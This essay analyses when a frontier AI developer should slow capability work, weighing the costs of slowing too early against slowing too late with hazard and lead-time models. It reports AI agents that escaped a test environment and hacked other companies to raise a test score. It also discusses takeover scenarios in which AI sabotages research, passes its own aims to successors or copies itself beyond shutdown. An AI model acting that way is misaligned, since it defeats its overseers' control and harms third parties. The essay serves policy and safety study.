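# When to Slow AI Development: The Costs of Using a Safety Lead Too Early or Too Late

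## The lead, the decision to slow down and the two ways to get it wrong

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of their employees warn that these systems could soon become too capable for anyone to control. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow the work that makes its systems more capable, put that effort into making them safer, and still stay ahead. But it can do this only for about as long as its lead lasts, and it has to decide when to slow down while the signs of danger are still ambiguous.

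One such sign came on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the incident was easy to dismiss, wrote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued against dismissing it because more capable agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such agents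 might be able to take over the entire internet. The incident may only show that the test environment was poorly secured and needs better security, or it may be an early warning of a failure that will do much more damage next time.

That same month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the US government should support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They wanted slowing down to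 be possible, but did not say when it should happen. People who share their concern have since given different answers to that question. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause but wants slower progress, while Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

### Four outcomes

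The *lead*, or safety margin, is the time that a developer or a country could stand still before its closest rival caught up. *Spending the lead* means slowing or stopping capability work so that safety work can catch up, which lets rivals come closer. A three-month halt uses up about three months of lead, and so, roughly, do six months at half speed. A developer that then returns to full speed keeps whatever lead is left, but regains the spent months only if it outpaces its rival again. The lead is therefore much like a fixed budget that a developer can divide up but largely spend only once.

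A *false alarm* is slowing down before the feared danger is present, and a *miss* is carrying on once it is. A slowdown in 2026 can therefore be a false alarm even if AI becomes very dangerous in 2028, and a false alarm does the most harm in that case.

The *point of no return* is the moment after which slowing down can no longer prevent the catastrophe. It is hard to locate. In a footnote to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, explains that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. One could draw the line late, at a billion deaths, or early, when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data center or when the US government can no longer shut down the frontier companies. The group prefers the early lines, although it finds them vague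 and expects people to disagree about them. They are the right ones for deciding when to slow down, because a slowdown only works while somebody can still enforce it.

Danger is either present or not, and the developer either slows down or does not, which makes four outcomes:

| | The developer slows down | The developer carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger is present** | The lead buys safety work when it counts. This prevents the catastrophe only if the lead is long enough and the work succeeds. | Miss. The danger grows without added protection, and after the point of no return any remaining lead is worthless. |
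| **Danger is not yet present** | False alarm. Rivals come closer, the benefits of AI arrive later, and less lead remains for a real emergency. | The lead stays whole and the benefits arrive on time. |

The developer does not know which row it is in when it chooses, and it may not find out afterwards. If it slows down and nothing bad happens, the danger may have been absent or the slowdown may have removed it. A developer that carries on without harm may likewise have judged the danger correctly or been lucky.

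The two errors also shouldn't be weighed separately, because a false alarm can lead to a later miss. A false alarm seems milder on its own, since it uses up months of the lead but leaves another chance, while a miss can be final. But a country with a twelve-month lead that halts for nine months over a false alarm has three months left when a real danger arrives, which may be too few.

### How long the lead is

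The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China, its closest rival, by about four to eight months in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The group attributes much of China's progress to algorithms discovered in the US and to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the US halted, that help would run out and China would close the remaining gap more slowly.

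By the definition above, the year is the lead. The four to eight months are a capability gap, meaning how long ago the leader had the capabilities the rival has now. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI pacing, therefore uses twelve months as the longest the leader can delay without being overtaken. The limit applies at every level of capability along the way, because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them. A year is long compared with the *takeoff period*, the stretch from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, that period lasts 18 months at full speed, and using the whole lead to slow down would extend it to 30.

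Only the capability gap can be measured, and estimates of it differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing center, CAISI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Its British counterpart, AISI, tested only hacking skills, using 70 narrow tasks, and found smaller gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, the lag had been six to ten months. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in general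 have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model beat the best American systems in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. First place in one kind of programming is weak evidence of overall parity, although Axios headlined its report on the release *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Estimates of the gap also depend on the method of conversion. The analyst scaling01 warns in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that estimating the gap from a trend line fitted to past models can hide a sudden break in the trend, and therefore reports the current gap separately.

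The newest reports disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. On November 27, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Sayem Ahmed, 2026) said the gap could be up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. A week later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, though it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

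Four to eight months therefore remains a fair summary of the gap, though three or nine is plausible. The estimate of a year is much less certain, because no rival has ever had a halted leader to catch up with and the figure depends on how much the follower borrows. If the crackdown on distillation works, the gap should widen, but a halt would then add less to it, because the follower would already be working without the leader's help. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, and a developer's unreleased systems may be further ahead.

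Theft could suddenly shorten the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a foreign state, so China might obtain a superhuman system right after its developer does. The group therefore thinks that slowing capability work while rushing to improve security could even give the US a larger lead at the level of capability where the lead matters.

All these figures are for countries. A single company's lead can't be longer than its country's, and it is often shorter because its closest rival may be in the same country. The US could use a year of lead if all its frontier companies slowed down together.

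Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a year is enough. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If Lifland is right, good timing can lower the risk but cannot make it very small, and the remaining years of slowdown have to come from an agreement with China.

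### How danger adds up

Comparing slowing down now with slowing down later requires a measure of danger over time. The usual measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, the hazard stays at 0.01 a month for twelve months, so *H* is 0.12 and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not happened earlier.

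Gan separates two sources of hazard and credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* builds up while a system of a given capability is in operation, since each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* comes with each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on the size of the advance, not its speed.

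Slowing down can increase the total hazard, because state hazard accumulates for as long as the advance takes. Suppose an advance takes 12 months at full speed, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.12 for the whole advance. At full speed, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. At half speed, the advance takes 24 months, so the cumulative state hazard doubles to 0.24 while the step hazard stays at 0.12, for a total of 0.36. A complete pause has the same problem, because it removes step hazard only while it lasts, and systems already in operation keep adding state hazard.

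Safety research done in the extra time can reverse this result. In the invented case, it would have to cut the hazard by a third on average to break even. Whether using the lead is worthwhile therefore depends on *safety productivity*, meaning how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard. Gan points out that nobody has measured this in units of hazard.

### Choosing the moment

Choosing when to act while information is still arriving is an *optimal stopping* problem. When someone sells a house, for example, offers come in one at a time, rejected buyers do not come back, and every month of waiting adds upkeep costs. The best strategy is typically to set a threshold price in advance, based on the cost of waiting and the likely spread of future offers, and take the first offer above it.

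The developer with a lead is in a similar position. Test results, incidents and new models arrive month by month, and each shifts the probability that danger is present. The developer cannot fully reverse a decision to use its lead. Waiting has option value because it keeps the choice open, but every month of waiting also adds hazard and may carry the developer past the point of no return. The solution is probably again a threshold, this time a probability of danger above which the developer should slow down. The threshold depends on how much lead is left, how fast the hazard is growing and how much the next few months are likely to reveal.

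The comparison with selling a house is imperfect. A house sells once, whereas a developer can slow down by half, or slow down and speed up again, and the AI Futures Project counts on the developer speeding up again if China comes too close. The developer therefore has to ration its lead over time, which a model with a single decision only approximates. The house seller also pays only for upkeep while waiting to see the next offer, however low it turns out to be. An AI developer gets some of the most telling evidence about the next system by building it, which brings the step hazard.

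## What is lost by slowing down too early

Nobody has halted frontier AI development for months and then found that the danger was absent, so most beliefs about the cost of a false alarm rest on argument. The closest thing to a test case is a pause that many people called for but no major lab adopted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent AI researchers and executives.

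### The 2023 letter in hindsight

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) think the call now "seems premature". They study a technology that society can scale up but not back down. People learn about it by building larger systems and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. The signatories wanted developers to hold off until they could be confident that more powerful systems would be safe. Developers built those systems anyway, and Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that the systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught us a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

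Since no harm followed, a pause in 2023 would have been a false alarm, but asking for one was not necessarily unreasonable, because the signatories could not know how the next models would turn out. The verdict also dates from early June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their test environment. The point about learning is stronger, because much of what researchers now know about misbehaving agents comes from systems that did not exist in 2023.

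Defenders of the letter can reply that the pause it proposed was very limited. As the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained, the pause covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives a better defence in a quote to Analytics India Magazine. He points out that OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI, and thinks both ended up racing anyway. He concludes that companies will not pause voluntarily, so "maybe we should build a pause button" for when things look much more dangerous. Building one takes years, so 2023 was not too early to start. This defence holds even if GPT-4's immediate successors were harmless, but it supports having the ability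 to pause rather than the actual pause the signatories asked for.

### Which costs come from being early

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Only two are about bad timing. In the first, a pause comes too early, and people conclude it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help. In the second, nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility.

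The other twelve could also undermine a well-timed pause. Regulators may produce paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks. An exemption for national security may push AI work into the military, where there is less oversight. Countries may cheat on an international agreement, or accuse each other of cheating. A government may build powerful controls to enforce the pause. A brief moratorium may become a permanent ban. These are reasons to be careful about how to pause, but they do not favor pausing later over pausing now.

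One item on the list even favors pausing early. A pause prolongs the world's exposure to existing AI systems, and the systems of 2023 were much less dangerous than those of 2026.

### The lead is gone when it is needed

The most serious drawback of slowing down early is that it uses up time the developer will need later. This argument took shape in the 2023 debate over pausing, and it assumes that the most valuable months come when dangerous systems are close but nobody has deployed them yet. Researchers can then study very similar systems, and governments have evidence to examine. A developer can extend this period only if it is still at the frontier when the period begins.

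If a careful lab slows down alone, years before AI becomes dangerous, its rivals carry on and dangerous AI arrives hardly any later. By then the careful lab has fallen behind, so a less careful one builds the dangerous system, and the careful lab can no longer slow development at that point. Anthropic has made a similar point about a pause by a single lab: "It would change who the front-runner is".

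If all the leading labs slow down together, dangerous AI arrives later and none of them loses ground to the others, but they all lose ground to everyone outside the group. In the AI Futures Project's example, the labs can use a one-year lead to stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If they halt for six months beforehand, they can stretch it only to 24. By the 2023 argument, then, the labs should not slow down together while dangerous AI is far off, but there is a strong case for doing so once it is close.

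This arithmetic treats the lead as a fixed budget, which may be too pessimistic. A rival that copies or steals from the leader also slows down when the leader does. If China needed the full year to close a gap of four to eight months, each month of standing still would close, on average, only a third to two thirds of a month of it. (The one-year lead already takes this into account, so it should not be added again.)

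The leader might regain some of its lead after a pause. Rivals can't copy discoveries the leader hasn't made yet, so once the leader returns to full speed, its lead should grow back towards the time rivals need to copy its work. Chinese models have stayed some months behind since 2023, which is consistent with this but could have other causes. If the lead does recover, a pause several years before the danger uses up little of it, and much less than a pause shortly before. Nobody has tested this, because no leader has halted and restarted.

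There is good evidence that rivals are close behind, but any estimate of how much lead an early pause would permanently destroy is conjecture. The 2023 argument also depends on developers recognising the valuable months when they arrive. One of its proponents expected to see them coming about a year ahead, because dangerous capabilities would start to appear in AI systems. A developer without agreed criteria for recognising those months could keep saving its lead indefinitely.

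The argument is also dated, because it was made against slowing down while dangerous systems were still far away. Amodei now believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If that is right, the months when a slowdown is most valuable may have begun, and the reasoning used against a pause in 2023 now supports slowing down.

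### Safety work on the wrong systems

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks, the ways an AI's aims might depart from what its developers intend, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

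Bostrom argues more generally that before a system exists, safety researchers have to work on its predecessors and on theory, without knowing which algorithms and designs will matter. Once they have the system, they can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at that point and builds it into several timing models. This assumption is plausible, but he does not derive it from data.

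*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports an objection to slowing down early. If safety work goes best just before the dangerous system arrives, the best strategy might be to get as close as possible, stop, and do the work there. In its strongest form, the objection holds that safety work done far in advance is useless. Even then, according to Grace's summary, an early delay is "fine" but gains little. Safety research on the wrong systems wastes the time a pause provides. Whether that matters depends on how much of the lead the pause used up and how much it delayed AI's benefits.

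Developers can also apply safety knowledge to more systems if they have it early. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgments of its behavior. Researchers including Amodei demonstrated it in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, which were even further from today's agents than GPT-4 was. Labs later used it to train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking out of their test environment, so early methods may help with later systems without being enough to make them safe. The bacteria comparison is therefore too strong as a general rule, although it may well describe the study of deception and of agents acting together, which researchers could hardly observe in 2023.

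### Lost credibility

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Joe Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term *capability restraint* for our ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. A false alarm could damage that ability. People remember that they gave something up and that nothing happened, so they are harder to convince the next time. This can happen even if the first pause is why nothing happened.

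The 2023 letter led to a small version of this. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. Three days later the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, used the letter to argue against this in *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause*. It noted that three years had passed and "humans are still around". It added that most of those who predicted extinction had retreated to predicting mass unemployment, while the unemployment rate was 4.3 percent.

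The letter probably did not change this group's mind, however, because the Internet Governance Project had published its case against a global pause well before Anthropic's call. It argued that a pause would be unenforceable, since rival governments will not trust each other enough to stop and nobody can compel a large country that refuses.

The people with the most influence over a slowdown do not seem to have held the letter against later calls either. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposal for pacing. Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Amodei thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, but he later advocated slowing down anyway. President Trump rejected the proposal, but according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), his stated reasons were that pacing would hand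 China an advantage and that "negative forces" were behind the concern, not that a prediction from 2023 had gone unfulfilled.

The evidence for a loss of credibility is real but limited, and it concerns a call for a pause that nobody heeded. An actual pause might do more damage because it would have caused real losses. A government that had held up its most valuable industry for six months would have to defend that decision to voters and investors, and its opponents would cite it when the next warning came.

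Early restraint can also make a developer's warnings more credible. People have reason to doubt a developer that warns of catastrophe while building the technology as fast as it can, and a developer that gives up revenue is harder to dismiss. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China before negotiations begin. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to Grech, Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours. This shows that one company's first step can prompt a rival to follow, but not that China would follow an American pause, because giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of lead.

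### Overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of unused computing power or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capabilities once the pause ends. Suppose regulators forbid training runs above a certain size for a year. Chipmakers keep delivering chips, and researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. When the regulators lift the ban, a lab can put a year's worth of both into a single training run and skip the intermediate models it would otherwise have built, tested and released. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that the world would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

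The 2023 letter was open to this objection because it asked for a pause on only the largest training runs, which would have let other research continue and better methods accumulate. A broader pause that also covered research and chip production would leave less of an overhang, but it would be much harder to enforce.

The objection to pausing too early is that labs gain months while their systems are fairly harmless, but may then catch up by moving faster through the later, more dangerous stages, when time is more valuable. In the worst case, an early pause shortens the period that safety researchers most wanted to lengthen.

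The size of the jump is conjecture. Chipmakers might build less if their best customers could not use the chips. Labs would also miss the practice of running very large training clusters, which is how they learn to run them. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) predicts nearly the opposite of a jump, arguing that rapid progress depends on a wave of investment that a pause would probably end. In this view, investors are easily scared off and would be hard to bring back, and AI would then advance only as fast as chips improve.

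Critics of pausing can't fully argue both that a pause causes an overhang and that it greatly delays the benefits of AI. If progress quickly returns to its old path after the pause, there is an overhang but little lasting delay. If investors stay away, the benefits arrive much later, but without a sudden jump. The result could also fall in between, with each harm smaller than critics fear.

### Less careful developers

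A slowdown can also change who does the work. In the letter's case, researchers who wanted to train a larger model could have moved to a company or country that did not take part. Grace summarises a version of this worry from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that campaigners have the most influence over American companies, especially the most careful ones, so their pressure slows down the developers they would prefer to see in front.

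Rivals can gain ground during any pause that does not cover them, but an early pause gives them more time to do so. Bostrom notes that when a leader slows down close to the danger, the pause expires once a competitor catches up. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. When a leader slows down years earlier, its rivals have time to hire its staff, win its customers and set the direction of the field.

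Some rivals are close enough to take over if a leading company pauses alone, but it is harder to show that they would be less careful. The most alarming incident of 2026 happened at OpenAI, one of the leaders. A leading company also has an interest in arguing against pausing alone. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This conflict of interest does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to want evidence on safety practices from someone other than the leader.

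Rivals do not always press ahead when one of them slows down. Grace lists valuable technologies that the world has pursued slowly or hardly at all for reasons of safety or ethics. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although either might make them more competitive and no treaty among them explains the restraint. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there. These cases are weak evidence about AI, though, because no cloning company was earning billions when countries began to hold back.

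### Delayed benefits

Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and that superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. If a six-month pause delayed such an AI by six months, about 31 million people would die in the meantime. The pause would not be to blame for all of those deaths, because new treatments take time to test and distribute, and the AI might fail or do harm. Still, the loss of life would be enormous if AI could do even part of what people hope. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, wants to slow down but does not deny this loss.

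A pause that comes too early delays the benefits of AI no more than a later pause of the same length, and may delay them less if labs catch up afterwards. It is worse only because it improves safety less.

Excessive caution has done this kind of harm before. Grace's examples of restraint include the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban delayed this research, though nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved, since the trials might have failed.

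Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that if AI development stopped, there would be little risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. The strep vaccine trials, which restarted only after about thirty years, cast some doubt on this. AI has far richer backers than a strep vaccine, so a stop that long seems less likely, though a regulator that has banned something may be slow to allow it again.

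Grace's main reply is that the stakes of stopping AI too much are "minuscule" next to the stakes of stopping it too little. That is hard to dispute if you count all future generations, since they would lose little from a delay of some years and everything from extinction. Bostrom's models include only people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay, and for them the two stakes are much closer.

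## What is lost by slowing down too late

Pausing early uses up months that a developer may need later, but a developer can also save its lead for so long that using it no longer improves safety. This can happen even to a developer a year ahead of everyone else, because a lead measures only the distance to rivals, and the danger may come from the developer's own systems.

### Acting after the dangerous step

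Developers find out what a new system is like by training it and then testing it, so the danger that comes with building it already exists when they read the test results. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 only after its agents had broken into other companies' computers. The pause could not undo the break-ins, but this mattered little because they did so little damage. If the agents had copied themselves onto computers outside OpenAI's control, pausing training would not have stopped the copies.

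In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model an extreme version of this. Two firms advance a technology, and disaster strikes as if the leading firm had crossed a threshold that neither firm can see. A firm that stops before the threshold can keep using what it has built without further danger, but stopping after crossing it achieves nothing.

Real developers would probably have more than one chance to stop, since an AI takeover is likely to happen in many steps, but some of those steps are hard to reverse. An AI that does much of a company's research could sabotage that research, or train the next model to share its own aims instead of the company's. The AI Futures Project wants to delay the moment when AI becomes capable of this, because safety researchers could then no longer trust the systems they rely on. A thief could copy a dangerous model and run it where its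 developer cannot switch it off. A rival could also reach the same level of capability, and the danger would then remain even if the developer halted its own work.

A developer may not notice that it has passed such a point. The AI Futures Project is confident that a sharp slowdown is right by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. But it warns that by the time people agree this milestone has passed, even more dangerous ones may have passed too, and a government that planned to act then may have changed its mind.

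### The last months may hold most of the danger

Waiting to slow down does more harm as AI speeds up AI research, because each month then brings a larger gain in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this for the takeoff period on a capability scale that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to cover the scale, about 15 for the first half and about three for the second. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard lies in the second half, and takes the overall chance of catastrophe, 75 percent, from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

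Suppose a company needs three months to act on a warning, because it has to repeat the tests, persuade its board and consult the government. Gan's numbers imply that the chance of catastrophe during this delay is about 2 percent in the first three months of the takeoff period and about 65 percent in the last three, assuming no catastrophe has happened before then.

Nobody has measured how the danger is distributed, but the contrast does not depend entirely on Gan's assumption. Even if the danger were spread evenly over the capability scale, the chance would be about 6 percent in the first three months and 50 percent in the last three.

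A partial slowdown also gains less time late in the takeoff period. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a company that cuts its research computing by 90 percent still advances at almost a third of its former speed. The last three months would then stretch to about eight. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries that when AI does the research, progress may be so fast that even a five- or tenfold cut in computing power gains little calendar time.

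### Safety work that takes months

A developer that has waited can give most of its computing power to safety research, but this makes up for the delay only as far as computing power can replace time. Researchers often have to see how one method fails before they can design the next, and outside auditors need practice before anyone can rely on their judgment. The AI Futures Project, for instance, would first require companies to use about 5 percent of their computing power for published safety research, adjust the rules until they worked, and then raise the requirement to about 25 percent.

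Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. If *m* is that share as a multiple of the normal 5 percent, safety learning runs at ½ + ½√*m* times its normal speed. Quadrupling the share makes it only 1.5 times as fast. A developer that gave all its computing power to safety (*m* = 20) would learn about 2.7 times as fast, so it would still need more than four months to learn what normally takes a year. In the model, a year's worth of normal learning cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

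The constants in this formula are guesses. Gan also assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff period. If safety research speeds up sharply once the dangerous system exists, as Bostrom expects, it achieves more in the late months than Gan's formula implies, and a developer that starts late loses less.

Early in 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent overall, and at perhaps 20 percent if Anthropic were in front with a three-month lead. Greenblatt expected the risk to be "substantially lower" with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but thought such a lead unlikely and gave no figure for it. These estimates are one researcher's judgments and do not come from a model. The difference between 40 and 20 percent also can't be attributed to the three-month lead alone, because the lower figure assumes that Anthropic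 is the company in front. Still, the estimates suggest that a developer that waits until only three months of its lead remain may face a high risk even if it uses them well.

### Pausing with the dangerous system running

State hazard continues during a pause because the newest system usually stays in use. A developer that pauses late is therefore exposed to a more dangerous system for the whole pause.

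Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* why slowing down later requires a longer pause. In their model, capability and safety are measured on the same scale, and safety advances more slowly than capability does at full speed. Disaster is possible only when capability is ahead of safety, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. If the gap is *D* and safety advances at speed *g*, capability has to pause for *D*/*g* for safety to catch up. If safety advances at half of capability's full speed, a developer whose capability is ahead of safety by three months of full-speed progress must pause for six months, and one that is six months ahead must pause for a year.

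The longer pause is also more dangerous per month, because it starts with AI further ahead of safety. If the monthly hazard is proportional to that distance, it starts at *κD*, falls as safety catches up at rate *g*, and adds up to *κD*²/(2*g*) over the pause. Starting twice as far ahead therefore quadruples the cumulative hazard.

A leader that waits too long may lose its reason to slow down, even though the danger has grown. The firms in the model care only about profit, which a disaster would end. When safety is close behind, the leader prefers to pause and let its rival catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety does. When safety is far behind, the pause would be so long and dangerous that the leader would rather race on and keep its lead.

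Unlike real developers, firms in this model can pause but cannot return to an older AI system. If a company caught an AI system trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, the AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw that system until the company had good safeguards. Withdrawal removes the danger only while the developer can still switch the system off everywhere, and the developer loses the revenue from it.

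### How the lead shrinks

The lead may also shrink while the developer holds it. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower country that starts six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

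In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at constant speed, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts.

The longest pause the leader can take alone is therefore also 12.0 months. Gan chose both the lag and the catch-up time to match the AI Futures Project's estimates, so this figure is not independent evidence about real leaders.

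Gan's results are more informative about how the lead changes over time. The lead shrinks fairly little if the leader does not use it. If both countries race at full speed, the catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9. In a version with a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, a leader that waits almost 15 months can still pause for 11.9 months.

Gan's model treats copying as gradual, so it leaves out the sudden loss of the lead that a theft could cause. A follower also catches up faster if it has more computing power of its own. One that had as much as the leader and copied nothing would need only 4.4 months to make up the same six-month lag. Two American companies probably resemble this case more than the United States and China do, so a company's lead over a domestic rival may allow a much shorter pause than its size suggests.

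The leader also does worse if it slows down mainly towards the end. The table gives Gan's figures for the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country while the follower races at full speed.

| What the leader does | If the danger ends when one country completes the takeoff period | If both countries carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Slows just enough to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
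| Gives capability research 5% of its computing power and safety 25% throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

The risk ceiling does worse than racing because it slows the leader mostly at high levels of capability. This lowers the leader's own risk, but the follower catches up at those levels, and the world then has two very dangerous systems instead of one. The last column shows how much the outcome depends on what happens after the leader finishes. If the follower carries on, the leader cannot make the world safe, however well it times its slowdown.

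In the joint pause Gan describes, both countries stop AI development and the gap between them stays the same. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work later can advance faster. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover cheating. In Gan's example, a kept agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5. As the time shrinks, reaching 32 percent takes more inspection, and after 18.9 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. If each inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last until month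 31.8, and if each cost twice as much, it would never start. The values and costs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. But a real agreement would also need stricter inspection over time, even if neither side gained any ground.

### When fear of a rival rules out waiting

So far we have assumed that the leader is free to choose when to slow down. In pre-emption models, each side moves early because it fears the other will move first, so neither side saves a lead to use later.

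Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies two firms whose models get better and safer with longer development, but the first to release wins the larger share of the market. Suppose quality after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*) and firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year. A firm without a rival would wait about 2.4 years and release at 91 percent of the maximum quality. With two firms, if the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, the first release comes after less than nine months, at about half the maximum quality.

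Qi sees the same pressure in Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that stopping unilaterally "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going.

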